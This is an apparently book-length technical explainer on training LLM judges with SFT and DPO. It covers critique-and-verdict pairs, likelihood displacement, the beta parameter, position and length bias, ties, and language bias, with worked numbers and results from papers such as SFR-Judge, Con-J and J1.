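4. The developers keep one judgement at random from those that pick the intended winner. If there are none, they drop the example.
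5. They balance the examples between A and B, train on them with SFT, and use the new judge to write the next round of judgements.

The modified prism question might give a base area of 12. Its correct answer, 8, is wrong for the original question, but the response would be as fluent and complete as the winning one. This probably explains why generating the losing response from a modified instruction works better than asking for a bad answer, which tends to produce obvious flaws. A judge trained on responses to modified instructions scored 83.8% on RewardBench, while one trained on deliberately bad answers scored 80.7%.

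The experiment started with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and used 20,582 reasoning prompts. Llama's RewardBench score rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same procedure with human labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset peaked at 87.0%. "Self-taught" is a slight exaggeration, because another model, Mixtral, wrote the responses and the first round of judgements. When Llama did both jobs, the first round reached only 81.4%. Each round restarts from the original Llama weights, so only the improved training text carries over.

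Balancing A and B did not remove position bias. The final judge scored 91.1% when the better response always came last and 85.5% when it always came first.

The label in this method is an assumption about how the two responses turned out, and it can be wrong. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues give a training example in which the user asks for the "difference in percentage" between 16,200 and 12,000. Both responses do the same calculation and answer 35%, but one calls the result a percentage difference and the other calls it a percentage increase. The critique gives them the same marks on four of five criteria and rates the first response one point higher overall for its more specific term.

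Filtering by verdict will rarely remove a pair of nearly equal responses. If each of the 15 judgements is a coin toss, all of them miss the intended winner for only about one pair in 32,768. For the pairs that remain, the judge trains on an elaborate justification for a very small difference.

### Pairs without critiques, and pairs that run backwards

SFR-Judge's training data includes two more kinds of DPO pair, both derived from the judgements above. In verdict-only pairs, the developers delete the critiques and change the instruction so that it asks only for a verdict. The prism pair shrinks to this:

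```
CHOSEN:   **Result:** A
REJECTED: **Result:** B
```

A critique may run to a hundred words, most of which serve to make it coherent, while a single letter determines whether the judgement is right. Wang and colleagues argue that training on the long text dilutes the signal about that letter. In verdict-only pairs, the two outputs differ only in the verdict. Training on these pairs also teaches the judge to answer without a critique when speed matters. Selene Mini's developers adopted the same idea and made 30% of their pairs verdict-only.

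Response deduction reverses the task. The judge gets the evaluation instruction, the user's prompt and a correct judgement, and must reconstruct the response or responses that the judgement describes. In the prism example, it would read that Response A gets 6 and Response B gets 5, then try to write both responses. The original responses are the chosen output, and a reconstruction by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the rejected output.

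The error "96 / 16 = 5" now appears in a chosen output because the target here is fidelity to the original response. A reconstruction will nearly always lose something, since no critique preserves everything in a response. The aim is to teach the judge what kind of response earns a given critique, though the measured benefit was small.

The final mixture of 680,000 pairs is 70% critique pairs, 15% verdict-only pairs and 15% response deduction pairs. The developers also balanced the labels so that the judge could not gain by favoring one verdict.

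### Checking the critique as well as the verdict

A critique may not support its verdict, even when the verdict matches the label. Wang and colleagues did not check for this in SFR-Judge's training data, but they argue that the omission did no harm, citing the quality of the trained judge's critiques.

Selene Mini's developers prompted a model to check whether each critique agreed with its verdict, and removed the chosen judgements where it didn't. *Atla Selene Mini* mentions no such removal for the rejected judgements, where mismatches were about 30 times as common. If those mismatches stayed in at the same rate, about 96,000 of the roughly 404,000 critique pairs would have a rejected text that argues for one verdict and gives another.

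How much this matters is unclear. When a rejected text correctly finds the arithmetic error but then picks B, DPO lowers the probability of the whole text, including the sound reasoning. But such a pair also penalizes self-contradiction. The finished judge contradicted itself in only about 0.1% of 3,000 benchmark evaluations, so any leftover misfits did not make it inconsistent.

Another check is whether a model can recover the preference from the rationale without being given the label. *RationalRewards* (2026) applies this to a judge of generated images. A teacher model is given the label and writes a rationale for it. The developers then give the teacher the rationale without the label, and keep the rationale only if the teacher picks the same image. This catches rationales that ignore the label or are too vague to decide anything. It is less good at catching false ones, since a rationale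 that confidently describes a flaw the image does not have could still lead the teacher to the right label.

A critique such as "Response A is longer, so A is better" would pass both checks, because it fits the verdict even though it gives a bad reason. To test whether better reasons make a better judge, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the critiques in 12,000 mathematics pairs. They dropped the pairs where GPT-4o disagreed with the human label and formed two groups of 3,181 pairs, one with top marks for both correctness and consistency and one with lower marks. The judge trained on the better critiques was right 67.6% of the time, against 64.3% for the other. Its own critiques were slightly more correct (4.25 against 4.15 out of 5) but no more consistent with its verdicts. The two groups contained different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

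Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, consider the quality of the argument when choosing pairs. Their method, DeCert, scores each critique from 0 to 1 on three criteria. Soundness is whether its claims are true and follow from one another. Coverage is whether it deals with the important differences, which a separate model lists without seeing the critique. Decision support is whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. The overall quality $Q$ is the geometric mean of the three scores, so one very low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43 instead of 0.63.

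With $O = 1$ for a correct verdict and $O = 0$ for a wrong one, the total score of a judgement is

$$Q_{\text{total}} = \frac{O + \lambda Q}{1 + \lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

A correct verdict scores at least $1/(1+\lambda)$ and a wrong one at most $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is smaller. A correct verdict therefore always ranks above a wrong one, however well each is argued.

DeCert collects eight judgements for each input, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If some verdicts are correct and others are wrong, the best and worst judgements form a DPO pair. If all eight are correct, DeCert pairs the best-argued judgement with the worst-argued one, provided their quality differs by more than a set threshold. A filter that compared only verdicts could not form these pairs. For the prism question, DeCert could prefer the critique that identifies the arithmetic error to the one that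 rewards a longer answer, though both pick A. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs come from inputs where all eight verdicts were correct.

Sun and colleagues also trained judges on the same source data using verdict correctness alone. Adding critique quality raised scores on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests for subtle errors and style bias, from 73.5% to 76.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 63.3% to 67.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. On JudgeBench, consistent accuracy rose from 48.3% to 52.0% and from 39.1% to 42.6% respectively, which is 12 or 13 more pairs out of 350. Some of the improvement may come from having more training pairs, because a verdict-only method gets no DPO pair from an input when all eight verdicts are correct.

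In all of these checks, a model decides what counts as a good critique. *EnGRICH* (2026) takes part of that standard from people. It uses human-written critiques to develop criteria, then extends them to 48,000 examples that have only a preference label. It compares a judge's critique with a list of key points and marks each point as matched, missing or contradicted. If the key point is that Response B's multiplication is wrong, a critique that only calls B less detailed has missed it, even if the verdict is right.

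## How do SFT and DPO learn from explained judgements?

Training changes a judge's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits its data. SFT and DPO use different losses, and several judges are trained to reduce a sum of the two.

### The SFT loss

A language model writes a judgement one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. For an input $x$ and an example judgement $y$ with critique $c$ and verdict $j$, the SFT loss adds up the cost of each token in the example:

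$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\; -\;\log \pi_\theta(j \mid x, c)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the judge with its current weights, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the judgement, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The loss is in nats because the logarithms are natural. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 nats, one with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The right-hand side splits the total into the loss on the critique and the loss on the verdict given the critique.

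During SFT, the model always continues the example's text, so it is trained to give the right verdict after a critique that supports that verdict. In use, it has to give a verdict after a critique it wrote itself, which may be bad.

### What imitation can miss

A model can learn the wording of good judgements without learning to judge. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, an earlier paper on Con-J, give the example "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2". With the numbers swapped, the sentence is an equally good judgement of some other pair. If the SFT examples include both versions, the model can most easily learn the wording they share.

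Suppose the untrained model has a loss of 10 nats on a sentence like this. A model that has learned the wording but picks the faulty answer at random has a loss of 0.69 nats at the first number and almost none afterward, because the rest of the sentence follows from that number. Its loss is 93% lower, even though it hasn't compared the answers. SFT can still teach the comparison in principle, since the model can eliminate the last 0.69 nats only by determining from the input which answer is wrong. But the comparison is the hard part of the task and accounts for a small share of the loss.

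*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect in mathematics. Training Llama-2-70B-Chat with SFT on solutions that reached the right answer also raised the probability of solutions that reached a wrong one, almost to the same level. This is consistent with Con-J, where SFT alone barely improved the base model.

*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) uses SFT to teach the judge to analyze answers step by step and DPO to teach it to find the errors in them. The paper illustrates this with a RewardBench question given to four models. Only the models trained with SFT judged it step by step, and only the one trained with both methods got it right. A single question doesn't show how often this pattern holds.

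### The DPO loss

DPO began as a shortcut for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the longer procedure, a scalar reward model scores outputs, and the language model learns to write outputs that score well. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it from drifting too far from a frozen reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to that problem, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by an exponential of its reward $r$:

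$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would take a sum over every possible output, which is impractical. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. With $y_w$ as the chosen judgement and $y_l$ as the rejected one, what remains is the DPO loss:

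$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ compares the judge's probability for a judgement with the reference model's. The reference model is normally the judge before DPO, so the log-ratio measures how far training has moved that probability. At the start, both log-ratios and the margin $m$ are 0, so the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$.

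Suppose that after some training, the chosen judgement has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one has −3. The chosen judgement is now 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected one has a twentieth of its old probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$ and the loss is $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$.

For the two sentences about logical errors, learning the shared wording would raise both log-ratios by about the same amount and leave the margin near 0. The loss falls only if the model gets better at naming the faulty answer. The critiques in real pairs also differ in style and content, so the model can lower the loss by using those differences instead.

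Each training step pushes the chosen judgement up and the rejected one down with equal weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. A pair that the model still orders wrongly, with $m = -0.5$, gets a weight of $0.062$. At $m = +0.5$ the weight is $0.038$, and it shrinks toward 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

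### How both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so very different outcomes can have the same loss. The table again uses $\beta = 0.1$, and its last column gives the change in the SFT loss per token for a chosen judgement of 150 tokens.

| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | What happened | DPO loss | Change in SFT loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
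| +2 | −3 | Chosen rose, rejected fell | 0.474 | −0.013 |
| +6 | +1 | Both rose | 0.474 | −0.040 |
| −1 | −6 | Both fell | 0.474 | +0.007 |

The result in the last row is common. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement, in which the chosen output becomes less probable even as the loss keeps improving. Every step pushes the chosen output's probability up and the rejected output's down, but the two outputs share the model's weights, so lowering the rejected output's probability can also lower the chosen output's.

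A language model scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of its internal state and a vector for that token. For example, suppose the chosen token has the vector (1, 0.2), the rejected one (1, −0.2), and a third token (0, 1). DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the difference between the first two vectors, which is (0, 0.4). A step five times that long raises the chosen token's score by 0.4, lowers the rejected token's by 0.4, and raises the third token's by 2. Probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% would then become 36%, 5% and 59%. The chosen token has become more likely relative to the rejected one, as DPO requires, but the third token has gained the most. The more similar the chosen and rejected vectors are, the less a step along their difference raises the chosen token's score.

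Razin and colleagues observed this even when they trained on one prompt with one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Most of the notable gains in probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", some of the probability went to "Yes".

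Verdict-only pairs are nearly the same case, since their chosen and rejected outputs may differ by a single letter. If probability shifts from "A" to a lower-case "a", at worst a program fails to read the verdict. If the judge may also declare a tie, probability could shift to that option and change the result. Razin and colleagues did not test judges, so this problem is possible but unmeasured.

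For longer outputs, they measured similarity by comparing the model's internal states over each whole text. The chosen text lost more probability in pairs that scored as more similar, while the number of edits between the two texts did not predict the loss. SFR-Judge improved when the same large model wrote both judgements, but judgements with matching styles may also be more prone to displacement.

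More training does not seem to reverse the fall in the probability of chosen responses. In the setting of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three.

### The combined loss

SFR-Judge, Selene Mini and Con-J all counter this by adding an SFT term for the chosen judgement. The form that Pang and colleagues introduced for mathematical reasoning is

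$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)}{|y_w|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the SFT term. In the table above, this term favors the rows in which the chosen judgement gained probability. It also keeps working after DPO has faded. For a judgement of 150 tokens and $\alpha = 1$, its upward push has a constant weight of 1/150, or about 0.007. DPO's weight starts at 0.05 and falls below 0.007 once the margin passes 2.6.

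In Pang and colleagues' experiment, plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions, while the combined loss raised it. After one round of training on grade-school word problems, accuracy was 73.1% with the combined loss and 61.8% with plain DPO. Running SFT before plain DPO gave only 60.3%, so an earlier SFT stage did not replace the term that the combined loss adds to DPO. Their pairs resemble judge data because a checkable final answer determined which solution was chosen.

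The three judges use the term at very different strengths:

| Judge | $\alpha$ | How the SFT term treats length |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge | 1 | Divides by the length of the judgement plus the input |
| Selene Mini | 1 | Follows Pang and colleagues |
| Con-J | 0.000001 | Adds up all the tokens |

For a 150-token judgement, Con-J's SFT term is about 6,700 times weaker than Pang and colleagues', so Con-J learns almost entirely from DPO. It still improved greatly on its base model, so not every judge needs a strong SFT term. One possible reason is that Con-J's training judgements come from the model itself and are already fairly probable.

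Wang and colleagues' published formula for SFR-Judge uses plain probability ratios where DPO uses their logarithms. This is almost certainly a misprint, since they call the objective DPO and take the combination from Pang and colleagues, whose formula has the logarithms. The division by input length may be another error. If it is intentional, it weakens the SFT term considerably, because a judge's input is usually much longer than its judgement. For example, a 1,350-token input with a 150-token judgement would reduce the term to a tenth of its size.

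Newer judges do not all use the combined loss. Sun and colleagues train DeCert with SFT and then DPO. *FairJudge* (2026) uses the standard DPO form, where the chosen output is a stronger teacher's judgement and the rejected output comes from the current judge or a weaker one.

The SFT term also has limits. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a combined loss on questions about financial filings. The chosen outputs stayed about as probable as before, apparently because the SFT term kept their probability from falling, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected outputs less probable. Accuracy dropped by 30 percentage points on a separate task, choosing one of five labels, but hardly changed on extracting facts from a passage. Most of the training pairs favored long analytical answers, while the labeling task required a label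 alone. Judges also have to give bare verdicts after training mostly on long critiques, so the result is a reason to test both formats. Yuan did not run a version without the SFT term and does not claim to know what caused the drop.

Choosing better pairs can help more than changing the loss. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but plain DPO cut its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drop occurred largely because most pairs contained two refusals. Adding an SFT term prevented it, and training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate further.

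### How a long critique dilutes the verdict

Suppose a critique has 150 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 nats each, and the judge is undecided between A and B, so the verdict has a loss of 0.69 nats. The verdict then accounts for 0.9% of the total loss of 75.69 nats, so SFT trains the judge almost entirely on the wording of the critique. In practice the verdict's share is often smaller, because a critique that ends by calling Response B better leaves little doubt about the verdict.

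DPO has a similar problem. A judgement's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. In the worked example, the chosen judgement's log-ratio could reach +2 if each of 150 tokens became 1.3% more probable, and the rejected judgement's could reach −3 if each became 2% less probable. The loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.474 through many slight changes of style, and the verdict might not change.

In a verdict-only pair, the whole gap must come from the verdict. If the judge starts undecided, a gap of 5 nats raises the odds of the right letter from even to 148 to 1. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of these pairs by training an 8-billion-parameter judge without them. Its average accuracy on pairwise benchmarks was 76.3%, compared with 80.9% for the full version, even though the judges wrote critiques in the test. The average correlation on rating benchmarks stayed at 0.68.

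Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, keep the critique and add a separate loss for the verdict token. One of the versions they describe compares the right verdict $j^\star$ with the wrong one $j^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} = \max\left(0,\; \gamma - \log \pi_\theta(j^\star \mid x, c) + \log \pi_\theta(j^- \mid x, c)\right)$$

The extra loss falls to 0 once the right verdict is $e^\gamma$ times as probable as the wrong one, and until then a longer critique does not weaken it. The critique $c$ comes from a sample that had already reached the right verdict, so it usually points to the answer, whereas in a verdict-only pair the judge has only the responses to work from. The extra loss therefore probably does more to make the verdict follow the critique than to improve the critique.

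Too much verdict-only data can also harm a judge model. *CompassJudger-1* (2024) reports that it made the model's outputs simplistic, like those of a reward model, and weakened its ability to write complex critiques. SFR-Judge and Selene Mini both use verdict-only data in a minority of their pairs.

### What beta controls

In the original reinforcement learning problem, $\beta$ weights the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, it sets how far apart the log-ratios must be to reach a given margin. A margin of 0.5 requires a gap of 0.7 nats at $\beta = 0.7$, 5 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ and 50 nats at $\beta = 0.01$. At a low $\beta$, the loss keeps changing the judge long after it has left its starting point, which allows it to specialize, while at a high $\beta$ the loss levels off early and the judge stays closer to its old behavior.

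Published values of $\beta$ are comparable only if the losses treat length in the same way. Yuan's $\beta$ is 0.5, but it multiplies the average log-ratio per token, whereas standard DPO uses the sum over the whole output.

Wang and colleagues varied $\beta$ when they adapted SFR-Judge-8B to contextual evaluation, in which a judge compares responses that are supposed to rely on supplied documents. They built 12,500 training pairs from RAGTruth, a dataset of responses with marked factual errors, by matching a factual response with a non-factual one to the same question. They trained the judge for three epochs at each of five values of $\beta$, from 0.7 to 0.01, and reported the best checkpoint. They tested contextual evaluation on the 2,000 pairs in ContextualJudgeBench and general judging on their usual seven pairwise benchmarks.

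As $\beta$ fell, the judge gained accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench and slowly lost some on the general benchmarks. At $\beta = 0.01$, it scored 55.6% on ContextualJudgeBench, with only a small loss on the general benchmarks. OpenAI's o1, a strong reasoning model from 2024, scored 55.3% on ContextualJudgeBench, which is a tie on a test of this size. An even lower $\beta$ might have done better, since 0.01 was the lowest value tested.

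Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model SFR-Judge-8B was made from, reached only 45.2% after the same training at $\beta = 0.01$. Wang and colleagues attribute the 10-point gap to the judge's broad earlier training. Some of the gap may come more specifically from training on similar data, because the judge had already been trained on RAGTruth, as a yes-or-no task, and on other datasets about unsupported claims. The experiment shows that a trained judge can be a much better starting point than a general model, but not how large the advantage would be in a field the judge had never seen.

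## How is a judge trained to compare two responses?

SFT and DPO work the same way for every kind of judgement. Pairwise training has a problem of its own, because the two responses must appear in some order and that order is unrelated to which is better.

### What a training pair contains

To turn a stored preference into a training input, the developer labels the two responses A and B in random order and uses the preferred response's label as the correct verdict. If the preferred response always came first, the judge could get every example right by always answering A.

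Under SFR-Judge's general prompt, the judge must choose the better response and cannot answer that both or neither are good. The prompt also includes an instruction that the order and length of the responses should not affect the result. SFR-Judge ends with a plain A or B, but some judges use other formats. Con-J writes a structured record with one field for the rationale and another for the better answer. JudgeLM (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) scores each answer before giving any explanation, and the answer with the higher score wins.

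A preference label shows which response won, but not how much better it is or whether either response is good. In the earlier prism question, the correct height is 6 decimeters. If response A says 6 and response B says 5, the label is A. The label might also be A if the responses say 5 and 50, even though both answers are wrong. When a pair has several votes, the share for each response gives some idea of the margin, but a single label gives none.

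### How much the order matters

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most judges favored the first response. Some recent models favor the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) had prompted models compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Excluding ties, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on 142 pairs and favored the second summary much less strongly.

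Trained judges can be just as sensitive to the order of the responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested RRM-7B, a trained reasoning judge, on pairs that differ in how well they follow instructions. It scored 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other. The average is 52.7%, barely better than guessing, so testing only the favorable order would have made the judge look much better than it is.

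Training can reverse the direction of a judge's position bias. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *J1* that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 67.4% on JudgeBench with the responses in one order and 42.3% with the order swapped. EvalPlanner, a DPO judge built on a Llama model of the same size, scored 38.2% and 62.8% in the same two orders.

Position bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). This makes it less harmful than it looks when a judge is used to rank a set of texts. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found that measures such as position bias correlate only weakly with ranking accuracy. Most of the inconsistency comes from pairs of nearly equal quality, and mistakes on those pairs hardly change the ranking. A judge can also be consistent but inaccurate.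 For example, one that always picks the longer response gives the same verdict in both orders.

### Training on both orders

The early remedy was swap augmentation. For each training example, Zhu and colleagues added a copy with the two answers swapped, along with their scores and the references to them in GPT-4's judgement. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3,500 examples, this raised consistency (the share of pairs that get the same verdict in both orders) from 73.5% to 78.9%, but raised agreement with GPT-4 only from 75.9% to 76.5%. Training on 10,000 examples without swapping gave about the same consistency and higher agreement, at 78.9%. But swapping required no new GPT-4 judgements, which cost about four cents each.

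Balancing the labels, as SFR-Judge's developers did, removes the advantage of always answering A, but it does not specifically reward consistency. Suppose three judges each see 100 pairs in both orders, which makes 200 inputs:

| Judge | Correct verdicts out of 200 | Pairs correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 100 on average | 25 on average |
| Ignores order, right on half the pairs | 100 | 50 |

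Rewarding each correct verdict separately gives the three judges the same reward. Their rewards differ only if the verdict must be correct in both orders of the responses, as in J1's consistency reward.

Whitehouse and colleagues compared these options on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers. Training on both orders instead of one random order raised consistent accuracy only from 38.3% to 39.1%. The consistency reward raised it to 43.9%, although accuracy in each order stayed at about 58%. On JudgeBench, training on both orders helped more, raising consistent accuracy from 36.6% to 42.0%.

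The table shows consistency before and after each change, whether or not the verdicts were correct. The J1 figures are 100% minus the reported share of verdicts that flipped.

| Judge | Change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Swapped copies added | JudgeLM validation set | 73.5% | 78.9% |
| SFR-Judge-8B | Full judge training | Six pairwise benchmarks | 71.9% | 89.0% |
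| SFR-Judge-12B | Full judge training | Six pairwise benchmarks | 69.3% | 90.1% |
| J1-Llama-8B | Training on both orders | PPE Correctness | 55.9% | 63.2% |
| J1-Llama-8B | Training with the consistency reward | PPE Correctness | 55.9% | 71.3% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows cannot be used to rank the methods. SFR-Judge's large gain is notable because its base models were already given prompts that warned against position bias. Wang and colleagues tried three prompts on the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, and none raised its consistency above 74%.

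Letting a model reason before it judges is an alternative to training it as a judge. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B on RewardBench pairs with its thinking mode off and on. Position consistency was 83.4% without thinking and 91.3% with it. In JudgeLM, writing the explanation before the scores raised consistency by only a fraction of a percentage point, and mainly made the remaining errors less one-sided.

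### Ties

People often see no clear winner between two responses. According to *TODO* (2024), ties make up 29.4% of a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations and 17.0% of UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties are most common when the two models are evenly matched, so discarding them makes preferences look clearer than they are.

The meaning of a tie depends on how it was assigned. In Chatbot Arena, a voter chose it. In JudgeLM's data, GPT-4 gave both answers the same score. Li and colleagues describe a third, widespread practice, in which evaluators run a judge in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts disagree. Such a tie may show only that the judge is biased. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and all of them would become ties even if one summary was clearly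 better. Zhu and colleagues also object that the rule doubles the cost and does not make the judge itself more reliable.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) distinguishes good ties from bad ones by constructing pairs of answers for which the right verdict is known. If two answers have the same content but one adds text that looks like citations, the judge should call a tie. If both reach the correct result but one supports it more completely, a tie means the judge missed a real difference.

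Many judges are trained only on pairs with a winner and a loser. "Tie" is never a correct output in training, so the judge is unlikely to output it later. If 29.4% of test pairs are ties, a judge that never outputs "tie" can score at most 70.6%. If it is right on 85% of the pairs that aren't ties, it scores 60% overall.

Scores are low on the Auto-J benchmark, which allows ties. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, a judge trained only for pairwise comparison, scored 93.3% on RewardBench but 57.3% on Auto-J. SFR-Judge-70B had the highest Auto-J score, 63.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the tie option. A lack of ties in the training examples cannot fully explain them, because GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored only 51.3%.

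Forcing a judge to choose can still be useful when a system needs a single winner. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs in which a judge had given both responses the same score, although one was better according to the reference labels. When asked to compare the two directly, the judge chose a winner 97.9% of the time and was right on 78.5% of the pairs. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the quality gap was small to 94.1% where it was large.

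### Con-J against scalar reward models

A pairwise judge takes more compute than a scalar reward model, so it needs some advantage to be worth using. Ye and colleagues trained Con-J and two scalar models from the same base model on the same human preferences. The data included about 120,000 pairs for text creation and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. One scalar model scored each response separately, and the other read both together before producing a number.

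| Model | Text creation | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.6% | 74.8% | 68.1% |
| Scalar, one response at a time | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.4% |
| Scalar, both responses together | 69.2% | 84.6% | 69.6% |
| Con-J | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

The difference is statistically significant only on text creation, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer Con-J for accuracy alone on mathematics and code. The two scalar models did about equally well, so Con-J's gain on text creation probably does not come only from seeing both responses at once. All three trained models beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on text creation, where these annotators' taste was apparently hard to guess without examples.

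### Length and formatting

Con-J had a clearer advantage when the training data contained a misleading pattern. Ye and colleagues took pairs of answers to mathematics problems in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. They lengthened the correct answer in a chosen share of the training pairs by adding a paraphrase of it, then lengthened the wrong answers instead in a test set. In a parallel experiment, they altered the formatting rather than the length.

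Con-J resisted both patterns better than the scalar model. It also did better than a version of itself trained without rationales once the length pattern affected more than about a third of the pairs, or the formatting pattern more than about a fifth. The two versions performed about equally well on unaltered test pairs, so in this experiment learning to write rationales mainly protected the judge from bad data.

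Judge training can also reduce a model's preference for longer responses. EvalBiasBench includes pairs in which the longer response fails to follow the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 58.8% of these pairs right before training, and the trained version, SFR-Judge-8B, got 88.2%. Judging from the percentages, there are only 17 such pairs, so the improvement is from 10 correct to 15.

A judge can reach the correct verdict by relying on length or formatting, for example when the better response happens to be longer. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RIGHTDIFF* that rewarding only the verdict encourages such shortcuts. Their judge first lists the differences between the two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. A factual error is material, while length is immaterial unless the prompt specifies one. The judge then turns the material differences into a rubric, applies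 it to both responses, and gives its verdict.

To produce training examples, a teacher model writes a rubric from a list of differences between the two responses, without seeing the responses again. This makes it harder for the teacher to invent criteria that favor the response it prefers. During reinforcement learning, the judge earns more reward for a correct verdict when the differences and criteria it lists match verified ones.

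The 8-billion-parameter version scored 82.6% on RewardBench's hard chat pairs, compared with 70.7% for the FARE judge of the same size. It did worse on the ordinary chat pairs, scoring 89.4% against FARE's 96.5%. Its overall score was 86.1%, close to FARE's 85.5%. The two judges were trained on different data, so the method may not account for all of the difference.

### Language

A judge may prefer an answer because of the language it is in. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. The judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. The preference for English is the difference between two accuracies:

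$$\text{English preference} = \text{Acc}(\text{correct answer in English}) - \text{Acc}(\text{correct answer in the other language})$$

A judge that is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 60% of the time when it is in Swahili has a 30-point preference for English. If it judged only the content, the difference would be about zero.

When the question was in English, the judges usually favored the English answer. When it was in the other language, the results varied. Aya-Expanse-32B, a general multilingual model, still almost always favored English, while M-Prometheus-14B, a trained multilingual judge, almost always favored the other language. M-Prometheus had the highest English accuracy of the open models but did less well in other languages. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because its training pairs never mixed languages.

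One possible cause is that models prefer more predictable text, and English text is usually more predictable to them. This explains only part of the bias. Predictability correlated weakly to moderately with the judges' preferences, and M-Prometheus still treated English and Chinese answers differently when they were equally predictable. By analogy with swap augmentation, a natural remedy would be to train on mixed-language pairs in which each language wins equally often, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

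### Ranking many responses

Comparing every pair among $n$ responses takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. For eight responses that is 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Scoring each response once takes only eight judgements. The pairwise verdicts may also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points to standard ways of turning such verdicts into a single ranking, for example by choosing the ranking that makes the observed verdicts most likely.

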